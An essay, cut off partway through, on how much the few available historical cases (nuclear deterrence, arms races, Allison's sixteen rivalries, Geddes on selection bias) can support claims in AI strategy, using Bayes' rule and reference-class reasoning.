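# How much a handful of historical cases can tell us about AI strategy

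## What AI strategists ask history to show

AI strategy is the study of how governments and companies should act as AI grows more powerful, including whether to race or bargain, what to restrict, and how to keep rivals from fighting over it. Much of the writing concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system has arrived yet, so strategists look to other historical cases, usually nuclear weapons and the Cold War. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, suggests in a document on international security that the closest historical analogue may be the first years of the Cold War.

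AI strategists have few historical cases to work with. There was one Cold War, with a handful of nuclear crises, and serious attempts to stop a technology are also uncommon. Social scientists call such evidence small-n, where n is the number of cases. A case is one past episode, such as a crisis, a rivalry or a ban, used as evidence for a wider claim. Ordinary statistical methods can't establish much from so few cases, but strategists still draw firm conclusions, including about whether states should threaten to sabotage each other's data centres.

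### Three arguments from history

Three arguments from history recur in AI strategy, given here in their bluntest form. The first is that AI deterrence can work because nuclear deterrence did. The second is that an AI race will end in war because arms races do. The third is that nobody can pause AI because nobody ever gives up a valuable technology.

The best-known deterrence argument comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance in AI. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering ruin in return. In their TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they write that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to the stability of MAD, and that AI may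 soon follow the same course.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, accepts that the Cold War stayed free of nuclear war but credits a different cause. He argues that each side kept forces that would survive a first strike, so neither could gain by striking. He writes that a standing threat to attack first "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already made the case for MAIM less dependent on nuclear history when answering earlier critics. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and rest their case on features of AI, such as the exposure of huge data centres to attack. But they still rely partly on the history. They credit MAD with helping to prevent nuclear war, and they answer the objection that MAIM does not satisfy MAD's assumptions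 partly by arguing that MAD succeeded even when those assumptions were under strain.

The arms-race argument is often made with very little support. *A Race to Extinction*, in the Harvard International Review, calls the dangers of arms races "well-established by history" and then turns directly to American fears, in the late 1950s, of falling behind the Soviet Union. When Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, used the word "entente" for an alliance he favoured, a writer in the magazine Current Affairs was reminded of 1914, when two armed blocs turned a small incident into a world war.

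Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, offers a historian's version of the argument. He likens the present to the years between 1957 and 1962, which ended in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he fears a similar crisis over Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most sophisticated chips. His comparison gives good reason to worry about races, but it is weak evidence that they end in war. The superpowers did not go to war over Cuba, and Ferguson notes that the nuclear race steadied during the arms control talks of the 1970s and 1980s.

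Other writers doubt that "arms race" is the right name. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites an earlier scholarly definition under which military spending in an arms race grows by more than 10 percent a year, and sometimes by 20 to 25 percent, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. Scharre finds that military competition in AI does not meet this traditional definition, but warns that it could still make wars faster and harder to end. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, ask how real the race is. They compare the American alarm over the Sputnik satellite in 1957 with the alarm over a language model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek in January 2025, which a leading senator described as AI's "Sputnik moment".

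The inevitability argument has become more pressing since September 2026. As Ferguson recounts in *AIpocalypse Now* (2026), Amodei called that month for slower improvement of AI models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him almost immediately. The investor David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, accused Amodei and Altman of wanting a cartel. If history shows that nobody can hold back a valuable technology, there is no point in debating a slowdown.

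In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue, on behalf of a company that wants to automate the entire economy, that people have little control over which technologies get developed. They begin with inventions that several people made independently. Two men an ocean apart found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for two inventors filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They infer that inventions arrive when their prerequisites do, whoever happens to be around. Then they list failed attempts to control technology. Catholic monarchies tried to censor the printing press, Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, and many countries built nuclear weapons despite efforts to stop them.

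They also address two awkward cases. The United States nearly ended nuclear power, but coal and gas could do the same job, so it lost little by doing so. They concede that human cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take at least decades to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. This leaves them with a narrower claim than "never": attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They also allow that people may be able to delay such a technology. A pause is a delay, so the essay could be entirely right and people might still be able to pause AI. Drago's direct reply, *Technocalvinism*, rejects the determinism outright and holds that people can steer which technologies come first.

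### What Hatz found in 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how 43 works draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, the most popular of these comparisons. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". She then read titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She included works that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded those that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case or theory, made no explicit recommendation for AI, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular AI applications.

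Those rules suit her purpose of collecting lessons. But under them, a scholar who studied nuclear history, decided it had nothing to teach about AI and stopped there would probably not appear among the 43. The review is therefore good evidence of how people use the analogy, but weaker evidence of how often the analogy is useful.

Hatz sorts the works into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, studied through the years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945 and the attempts at international control that followed. The second is international security, which includes deterrence, technology races and the control of advanced chips as a counterpart to the control of uranium. Work on the third area, international institutions and agreements, often draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear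 sites, though most writers stress how badly that model fits software. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, where the models are the rules for nuclear power stations and aviation, including risk thresholds fixed in advance, a strong outside regulator, liability law and incident reports.

Lessons grouped under the nuclear analogy rest on different amounts of evidence. Ferguson counts 436 nuclear reactors in operation, so a lesson about reactor safety can draw on decades of experience with hundreds of reactors. But a lesson about deterrence between superpowers draws mostly on one rivalry.

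Hatz defends the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons against critics, who usually attack it by listing differences between the two. She answers that scholars use the analogy in several ways that require some common ground but not close similarity. It gives them a language for discussing strategic problems. It also provides cautionary lessons, and differences can help here, since it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it widens the range of policies that people will discuss, because governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing control of atomic energy to an international body. Hatz also repeats two warnings about method from these scholars. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals, so nobody can observe how the 1940s would have gone without the spies. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe point out that their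 own study covers only one case.

### Five uses of a case

Hatz's list helps because it separates purposes that a single historical example often serves at once. For judging evidence, it is useful to go a little further and distinguish five purposes, which need very different numbers of cases: proving that something is possible, estimating how often it happens, showing what caused it, supplying concepts, and giving a warning.

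One sound case is enough to prove that something is possible. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up intermediate-range missiles, even though a banned missile and a permitted one looked identical from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts checked compliance by building equipment that told the two apart by their neutron emissions. The treaty therefore disproves the claim that hostile powers can never verify an arms agreement. But we can't infer from one success how often such efforts fail, or whether another would come in time. Anthropic, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, cites the same treaty but notes that such regimes took decades to build and says, "We don't have that long."

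Claims about frequency require far more evidence. Testing the claim that arms races usually end in war requires a count of all arms races, including those that petered out, and there must be a good many of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that historians agreed on ten arms races and that five had ended in war. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about a fifth to about four-fifths. Dozens of cases would narrow the range to something a planner could use. A single case would give a rate of either zero or 100 percent, neither of which is a meaningful estimate.

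Fewer cases can support a claim about a cause, but they have to be the right ones. At a minimum, it takes two cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the suspected cause, or one case with good inside evidence, such as minutes in which leaders explain why they held back. The dispute between Mazarr and MAIM's proponents is about a cause. They agree that no nuclear war took place but disagree about which feature of the Cold War prevented it, so more years of peace under the same arrangement would not settle the dispute.

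Concepts do not strictly need historical cases. The idea of a secure second strike, a force that can retaliate after absorbing an attack, would be just as clear if nobody had ever built one. Iskander Rehman, in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, says the nuclear analogy has only "a partial utility" but thinks strategists will find much of value in Cold War theory, since no other body of strategic thought matches it on escalation or mutual vulnerability. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of nuclear rivalry and patent races. In the model, investment in safety can raise the total risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner. This result depends on the model's assumptions rather than on any historical case.

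One case is enough for a warning, and even a near miss may suffice. For example, Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. In his study of the project, Ord uses this to argue against any plan that delays AI safety work until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would learn the key ideas and stay close behind. A planner can act on this warning without knowing how often secrecy fails, if precautions are easy and failure would be terrible. If a precaution is burdensome or dangerous, as sabotage would be, the planner needs to know how likely the threat it guards against is, which again requires a frequency.

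Hatz's three functions correspond to concepts, warnings and, more loosely, proofs of possibility, and her defence of the analogy seems right for those uses. The three popular arguments mostly depend on the other two uses, estimating frequencies and identifying causes. "Arms races end in war" and "nobody ever gives up a valuable technology" are claims about frequency, and "deterrence worked" is a claim about cause.

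### How far one case should move an opinion

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence is worth. The probability someone gives to a claim before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. A claim with probability 75 percent has odds of 3 to 1, because it is three times as likely to be true as false. For two rival hypotheses that between them cover the possibilities,

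posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

An example with invented numbers shows how two people can update correctly on the same case and still disagree. A superpower crisis ends without war. Under one hypothesis, fear of nuclear retaliation restrained the leaders, and peace had a probability of 90 percent. Under the rival hypothesis, the fear made no difference and crises this severe usually lead to war, so peace had a probability of 30 percent. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Someone who began at even odds on the first hypothesis should move to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. Someone who began at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.

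The ratio falls to 1.125 if the rival hypothesis is instead that the fear made no difference and leaders mostly back away from such crises anyway, so that peace had a probability of 80 percent. A person at even odds then moves only to about 53 percent. The crisis's value as evidence depends on how likely the alternative made the same outcome, and arguments from history very often leave the alternative out. Arguments about deterrence are especially prone to this. Deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", in a line from Freedman and Michaels that Fujimoto and Benz quote, but the outcome is the same when nobody meant to attack.

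The same arithmetic explains why one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while a string of confirming cases does little to establish it. If states never give up a technology with large and quick advantages, the probability of finding one that did is zero, so one genuine instance reduces the claim's probability to zero, whatever its prior was. A defender of the claim can only dispute that the instance is genuine, which is roughly how Barnett and colleagues treat cloning.

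In the other direction, we can compare "attempts at control always fail" with "attempts at control fail 80 percent of the time", again an invented figure. Each failure has a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, so it favors the first by a ratio of 1.25. The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so the four failures in the essay (the press, the machinery, encryption, nuclear weapons) give a combined ratio of about 2.4. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the first now has a probability of 71 percent.

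Even that is generous, because it treats the four cases as a random sample of all attempts at control. Authors choose illustrations because they fit. A person looking for four failures would find them whether the true failure rate was 100 percent or 80, so the ratio is close to 1 and the opinion should hardly change.

### The order of work

How someone found the cases can matter more than the cases themselves. The first step is to settle on the claim, because "nobody can pause AI" and "nobody can forgo AI for ever" need different evidence, and an argument that switches between them will seem better supported than it is. The next step is to choose the reference class, or set of comparable events. The base rate, the share of those events that had a given outcome, depends on which events are included. Fujimoto and Benz are open about how they chose their reference class. They take nuclear arms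 control as their main precedent partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about it, which is a sensible way to reach readers but doesn't show that it is the closest match.

The next step is to ask how the cases came to anyone's notice. Counting them comes after that, because a careful calculation on an unrepresentative sample gives a precise but wrong answer. The search for a cause follows the count, because it is unclear whether there is a pattern to explain until the cases have been counted.

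The last step is to apply the lesson to AI, and this step can fail even when the earlier ones are sound. Ferguson writes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss arms limits until they had caught up with the United States. He then urges China to negotiate over AI now because it is behind. He may be right about what China ought to do, but his precedent suggests that the weaker power will refuse. To expect China to agree, he needs to identify a relevant difference between the two rivalries.

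## Choosing which past events are comparable

The crisis over Taiwan that Ferguson fears would be a confrontation between two nuclear powers, a quarrel over an island, a dispute about a great power's client, and a clash between an established power and a rising one. There is no reason to expect all these kinds of event to lead to war equally often.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing comparable events the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of events, described it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). A single event belongs to many classes, and its probability depends on which class is used. He advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works for a life insurer, who can narrow the class from all men to forty-year-old men who smoke and still have thousands of deaths to count.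 It helps much less with superpower crises, where two or three sensible restrictions leave no cases.

Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that replacing Reichenbach's view of probability with another doesn't solve the reference class problem. On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible outcomes that are favourable, so the answer changes with how one divides up the outcomes. On the logical view, it is the degree to which evidence supports a claim, so the answer changes with the evidence one includes. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a type of set-up to produce a result, but any actual set-up belongs to many types.

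Subjectivists, who treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, can avoid the problem by allowing any internally consistent set of beliefs. But then they have no grounds for preferring one forecast of war to another, and if they add that beliefs should match known frequencies, they must say which frequencies. Hájek calls the views that escape the problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions. He proposes treating conditional probability as basic, so that war has a probability only given some description of the situation. He concedes that people still have to choose which description to act on.

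Hubert's *Reviving Frequentism* (2020) is more hopeful about finding a privileged reference class. It starts from physics, where every system has a space of possible states, and defines probabilities as the long-run frequencies that almost all starting states would produce. The physics determines that space, so it doesn't depend on the forecaster's preferences. But Hubert accepts that some ordinary uses of probability don't fit this definition and need a different account. The chance of a war over Taiwan is surely one of them, since nobody could write down the relevant states. Even if Hubert is right about gases and dice, a strategist still faces the choice that Hájek describes.

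### Forecasting from a reference class

Planners of roads and railways have a method for choosing comparable past events. It goes back to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story from an article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The team's members each wrote down how long the work would take, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He said about 40 percent had given up, and he could recall none that had finished in under seven years. He also thought their own team was slightly below average. The team continued anyway and finished eight years later.

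Kahneman and his collaborators call a forecast based on the details of a plan the inside view, and one based on how similar plans turned out the outside view. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster first chooses a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The forecaster then finds the distribution of outcomes in that class and places the new project within it, moving it away from the middle only if there is evidence that it differs from the others.

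For roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. Four-fifths of them had overrun their budgets by 32 percent or less. A ministry that will accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore add 32 percent to its estimate, so a £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million. A ministry that will accept an even chance of overspending needs to add only 15 percent. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup applied the corresponding figures for rail to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had allowed about £320 million, including a margin for optimism. Arup calculated that they would need £400 million to be 80 percent confident of staying within budget.

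The method suits road projects because there are many of them and they go wrong in similar ways. Flyvbjerg's team used statistical tests to check that the risk of an overrun was similar within each category. An overrun also means the same thing on every project, and new roads keep opening, so anyone can check whether 32 percent was about right.

Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most when a project is new to the people running it but uses familiar technology, such as a city's first metro. He acknowledges that the right reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any before. Both problems apply to superintelligence. Steam power, electricity and nuclear weapons are a plausible reference class for it, but three cases are too few to give a distribution of outcomes, and they differ from one another about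 as much as any of them differs from AI.

### The quarrel over the outside view

People who debated advanced AI on blogs and forums knew Kahneman's work and tried to apply it. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson compared AI to the accelerations in economic growth that came with farming and industry. A third jump of similar size would make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of about fifteen years. Hanson expected the gains to spread widely, as they had before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thought this comparison was superficial and expected a single self-improving system to pull far ahead. He preferred to reason from how such a system would work, but he sometimes cited the evolution of the human brain as a precedent, because it gave one species an enormous lead over the rest.

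In 2010 the LessWrong contributor "taw" proposed a third class: beliefs that a new world, whether good or evil, is about to arrive. By taw's count none had ever come true, which would put the chance of transformative AI near zero. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view beats the inside view on problems that share their causes, such as building projects. Elsewhere, he said, people were announcing a class to end the discussion. Forum regulars came to call trading rival classes "reference class tennis".

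Each reference class supported what its proponent already believed. Hanson's had two members and Yudkowsky's had essentially one. The third had many, but only because taw filled it with failed prophecies. The physicists who in 1939 expected a bomb that could destroy a city also correctly believed that a changed world was coming.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that people had stretched the phrase to cover extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound strange. Kahneman's evidence supports forecasting from a well-matched class of past cases but doesn't automatically support these other methods, so Kokotajlo asks people to drop the phrase and name the method they are using. Naming the method also helps when arguing from history. "The outside view is that war is likely" sounds like a measurement, while "A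 Harvard team chose sixteen rivalries and found that twelve ended in war" leads a reader to ask how the team chose them.

### Sixteen rivalries, twelve wars

The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. The political scientist Graham Allison named this danger "Thucydides's Trap", and his Harvard project set out to find every instance in the past five hundred years. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen, twelve of which ended in war. In a 2015 article reproduced by the Belfer Center, Allison asks whether the United States and China, the two countries AI strategists usually mean when they write about a race, can escape the trap. Other writers use the count as a base rate. Oriana Skylar Mastro, in Cato Unbound's *Maintaining America’s Position Is the Real Goal* (2018), takes it to show that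 peaceful transitions occur in only 25 percent of relevant cases.

The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* defines a case as any instance since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power, either in a region, such as continental Europe, or in a domain, such as control of the seas. It defines war as military conflict that kills at least 1,000 people a year. To find cases, the researchers went through standard histories and surveys of great-power war, noted every rivalry described in these terms, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle differences between accounts.

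This is more than most people who argue from history do, and deferring to other historians made it harder for the team to invent cases that suited its thesis. But the rule has no numerical threshold. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of national power, so a good deal rests on judgement, and some of the judgements are debatable:

- Portugal and Spain settled the first rivalry by treaty in 1494, before the start date. They had also fought from 1475 to 1479. The researchers attribute that war to a disputed inheritance rather than to Spain's rise, and so count the rivalry as peaceful.
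- The Second World War supplies two cases, one for Germany and one for Japan, whereas four wars between Britain and France from 1689 to 1763 make up a single case.
- The list itself seems to have changed. A commentator on Allison's 2015 article, in Ricochet's *China and the Thucydides Trap*, describes three peaceful rivalries after the atomic bomb. The current file has two, yet the total is still twelve wars in sixteen.

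The rivalries also lasted for very different lengths of time. The listed wars between the Ottomans and the Hapsburgs run from 1526 to 1699. A rivalry that goes on for generations has many more chances to produce a war than one that lasts twenty years. The "75 percent" figure doesn't cover a fixed period, so it doesn't give the probability of war by 2035, which someone planning for AI would need.

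Global Policy's *The Trap in 'The Thucydides Trap'* describes how Richard Rosecrance and Jia Qingguo examined seven cases in 2009, all of which are now among Allison's sixteen. Six of the seven led to conflict, though not always to war.

Changing which of Allison's sixteen cases count can produce almost any answer, even with his list and outcomes left as they are. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* (Wan, 2026) divides the cases by whether alliances played a part. The other divisions in the table use the dates and "domain" given for each rivalry in the case file.

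| Rivalries counted | Wars | Cases | Share ending in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Early twentieth century onwards | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| After 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Both sides had nuclear weapons | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Domain at least partly global | 4 | 7 | 57% |
| Domain purely regional | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| With alliances, according to Wan | 9 | 10 | 90% |
| Without alliances, according to Wan | 3 | 6 | 50% |

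The rivalry between the United States and China fits several rows of the table, so a pessimist can cite 89 percent and an optimist can cite zero from the same document. The rivalry falls after 1945, both countries have nuclear weapons, and they compete over East Asia and the world economy. The United States has many allies, while China's only mutual defence treaty is with North Korea.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they may seem, because two peaceful cases are compatible with a considerable risk of war. The two cases are the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany against Britain and France, which were its allies throughout and had little reason to fight it. Wan considers only the two world wars and the Cold War comparable in scale to the present rivalry, and finds the Cold War the most instructive. That may be a good choice, but it means relying on a single analogy again instead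 of a base rate.

### What the critics dispute

Steve Chan objects in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations* (2021) that Allison never explains how he identifies rising and ruling states, and that he omits many cases in which one state peacefully overtook another. Chan had given examples in *Thucydides’ Trap* (2019), a commentary for the Singapore institute RSIS. He argues that if Germany peacefully overtook Britain and France after 1990, then so did China, which also overtook Russia and Japan. Japan had earlier overtaken Britain, France and the Soviet Union.

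Chan doesn't do the sum, but those seven pairs would bring the count to 12 wars in 23 cases, or 52 percent. He also names wars that Allison left out, including Prussia's war with Austria in 1866 and the Spanish-American War. With those two added the count is 14 in 25, or 56 percent. (He lists the Crimean War as missing too, but the current file includes it.)

Allison has a fair answer to part of this. A country can produce more than another without threatening to displace it, and Japan in the 1970s was hardly about to take Britain's place in the world. But if economic overtaking isn't enough, it's hard to see why Germany after 1990 is on the list. The list doesn't consistently follow either a stricter rule, which would drop Germany and give 12 in 15, or a looser one, which would let in most of Chan's examples.

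Jack Levy, a scholar of the causes of war, raises a different problem in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), a set of reviews of Chan's book on the trap. He argues that power shifts within a region differ from shifts at the top of the global system and presumably carry different risks of war. Allison mixes the two. The table suggests that the distinction matters, since 57 percent of the global cases ended in war, compared with 89 percent of the regional ones, though recoding a single global case would change the global figure by 14 points.

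Levy also thinks Allison is wrong to treat the First World War as a struggle between Britain and Germany. Their naval race was more or less over by 1911–12, and German leaders worried most about Russia's growing strength. On this reading, Germany changes from the rising power to the one that fears being overtaken and strikes while it still can. Anyone drawing a lesson for Washington or Beijing needs to know which of these happened, but the war counts as one of the twelve either way.

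Graduate students and faculty at New York University replicated the project. They found that it states an objective but no clear research question, and that it never formally defines "rising" and "ruling" power. They also think war is the wrong outcome to study, since tensions build up long before it, and would prefer to measure the quality of relations between the two states. War seems the better choice, though, because relations can be poor for decades without anyone dying, and two researchers can check whether a death toll reached 1,000.

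The replication can't show whether Allison's researchers chose the right sixteen cases, because the New York University team says it used the same hypothesis, variables, method and literature as they did. Repeating the study this way can catch mistakes in reading the histories, but testing the choice of cases would require a different selection rule or a different set of histories.

Mastro would measure a different outcome. She points out that American strategists would still see a peaceful loss of first place as a failure, and she would rather know when ruling powers have managed to stay on top. Her question covers many of the same rivalries, but it can't be answered from the finding that 12 in 16 ended in war.

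Allison's team answers complaints about selection by saying that it sought, in the Belfer Center's words, "not a representative sample but the entire universe of cases", so the standard problems of selection bias don't arise. That would be a good answer to the charge of an unlucky or slanted sample if the list were complete, but the project is still looking for further cases, including rivalries between lesser powers. Even a complete list wouldn't answer Chan, who argues that the team defined the universe of cases wrongly.

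Allison's team found its rivalries in histories of great powers and great wars, and historians may be more likely to describe a rivalry as a threat of displacement if it ended in fighting. A rivalry that faded away may never have been described that way. If so, the cases were selected on the outcome, even though the team included every case it found. And even if the list of past cases were complete, anyone who uses the figure to forecast relations between the United States and China is treating those cases as a sample from a population that includes a future one.

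### Fixing the class in advance

The simplest protection is to write down the inclusion rule before looking at how the cases ended. For rivalries, the rule could borrow a threshold from power transition theory, an older line of research on the same question. Its researchers treat two states as equals once the challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's power, as Levy explains in the DiCicco and colleagues roundtable. One person could apply that threshold to economic and military data to list pairs of states and dates. A second person, who had no part in making the list, could record which pairs went to war.

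Someone still has to use judgement to choose the measure of power. Chan notes that one widely used index, based on things like steel output and the number of soldiers, showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States shortly before the Soviet collapse. But if a bad measure is fixed in advance, its errors at least don't depend on the conclusion.

Conditions that depend on motive are riskier. Power transition theorists expect war mainly when the rising state is dissatisfied with the existing order, which lets them explain why Britain and the United States never fought over first place. The idea is plausible but easy to abuse. Chan complains that scholars tend to label a state "revisionist", meaning bent on overturning the order, after it has fought against their own side. If historians judged challengers to be "dissatisfied" because they fought, a set of cases limited to such challengers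 will show a high rate of war.

Calculating the rate of war for several defensible classes of cases is better than relying on one. If they all gave between 60 and 80 percent, a planner could stop arguing about where to draw the boundary. Allison's cases give anything from zero to 90 percent depending on how one divides them, and a report that gives only the 75 percent figure hides that range. Trying many divisions and publishing only the most striking one would also mislead, because with sixteen cases and a few dozen features to sort them by, some feature will separate the wars from the peaceful outcomes by luck. Wan's division by alliances may reflect a real cause, since alliances did draw states into the First World War, but the 90 percent figure isn't enough to establish that, because he already knew the outcomes when he divided the cases.

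So each class also needs a causal reason for its boundary. By the case file's accounts of the four peaceful rivalries, the pope's power to excommunicate helped to restrain Spain and Portugal, and Britain gave way to the United States because it faced nearer threats. Germany after 1990 chose economic integration over military strength, and most historians credit the fear of nuclear destruction for the peace between the superpowers. Of these restraints, the fear of nuclear destruction most plainly applies to the United States and China. If that fear is powerful, there are grounds for setting the pre-1945 cases aside, but not if leaders stumble into war whatever weapons they have.

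A causal reason can also justify setting aside the whole list. MAIM depends on a state sabotaging a rival's AI project before it matures. The most relevant cases are therefore attacks on unfinished weapons programmes, such as Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and what the target and its friends did next. The 1652 trade war between England and the Dutch Republic has very little relevance to MAIM.

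## Checking how the cases were selected: the evidence on deterrence

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because they had the outcome one wants to explain. Allison's team may have done this unintentionally if historians write more about rivalries that led to war. Many researchers do it on purpose, studying wars to learn why wars start, or countries that escaped poverty to learn how they became rich. But a study of only those cases can't distinguish a cause of the outcome from something equally common in cases that ended differently. If every rivalry that ended in war had a proud ruler on one side, pride may have caused the wars, or proud rulers may have been just as common in rivalries that stayed peaceful.

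### Five fast-growing countries

The political scientist Barbara Geddes published a well-known test of this kind of argument in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Scholars who wanted to explain rapid industrial growth usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth. Many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow, and they had sensible reasons. Weak unions might attract foreign investors, for example, and exporters needed cheap, disciplined workers.

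Geddes pointed out that this conclusion assumes slow-growing countries repressed their workers less, which the scholars hadn't checked. She took the developing countries for which the World Bank collected data, added Taiwan, and left out rich oil exporters, communist countries, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Using human rights reports from the US State Department, she scored each country's labour repression from 1 to 4. India got a 1, because its unions were free and its workers often went on strike. South Korea and Brazil got a 3. Syria got a 4, the score for countries where the government banned or completely controlled unions, strikes hardly ever happened, or violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982.

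Across this wide sample the link disappeared, and slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones. The line of best fit sloped slightly downwards, and R² was 0.07, which means that a straight-line relationship with repression accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in growth.

Choosing countries by region can have the same effect as choosing them by growth. Among seven East Asian countries, R² was 0.56, so a specialist in the region would have had some reason to think that repression worked. But East Asian countries grew by an average of 5.2 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so a researcher who picks East Asia mostly picks fast growers, even without considering growth.

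Geddes says her test is too simple to refute the theory, since other differences between countries could be hiding a real effect. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, doubt that selection explains her result. They note that keeping only cases with high outcomes normally makes a real relationship look weaker. Cases with little of the cause pass the cut-off only if something else raises their outcomes, which flattens the fitted line. In their constructed example, dropping the cases with lower outcomes reduces the slope from 0.77 to 0.18. Geddes found the opposite, a stronger link among the fast-growing East Asian countries.

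Collier and Mahoney suspect that repression has different effects in different kinds of economy. They also question her test on the more advanced developing countries, where she again found no straight-line relationship. They think she would have found a substantial positive relationship if she had added three East Asian countries and reclassified Chile, Argentina and Uruguay.

They may be right about repression, but the original argument is still bad. Their point about slopes applies to the East Asian comparison, where there was a correlation to explain, but Geddes found no relationship between repression and growth among the five countries. The scholars had inferred that repression was a cause of growth because all five countries were repressive, and without slow-growing countries to compare, they couldn't tell whether repression was unusual.

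Cases that share an outcome can still show that a condition isn't necessary for it. A single country that grew fast with free unions, for example, would show that fast growth doesn't require repression. Such cases are also a good place to look for causes nobody had thought of, and Geddes calls them "ideal for digging into the details of how phenomena come about". But they can't show that a shared trait makes the outcome more likely, because that requires knowing how often the trait occurs without the outcome.

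### Two counts of the same crises

Deterrence poses a harder problem, because states do some of the selecting themselves. A crisis occurs only if one state decides to challenge another, and that decision depends partly on whether it expects the other to fight. Signorino (2002) makes a similar point about politics as a whole, writing that "history is one grand selection model".

Political scientists distinguish between general and immediate deterrence. General deterrence keeps a state from making a challenge, while immediate deterrence stops it from attacking after it has made one. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) note that general deterrence has failed once a crisis erupts. The defender then has to persuade its adversary to back down. Deterrence is "extended" if the defender is trying to protect another country.

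In the late 1980s and early 1990s, two pairs of researchers disagreed sharply about how often extended immediate deterrence works. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett collected 58 cases, going back to the colonial rivalries of the late nineteenth century, and counted 34 successes, or 59 percent. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined most of these cases and some from an earlier version of the list, 67 in all. They accepted only ten as real deterrence encounters and counted at most two of those as successes.

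They broadly agreed that deterrence requires a challenger contemplating an attack on another country and a third state that commits itself to that country's defence. But they disagreed about how to recognise these conditions in the historical record.

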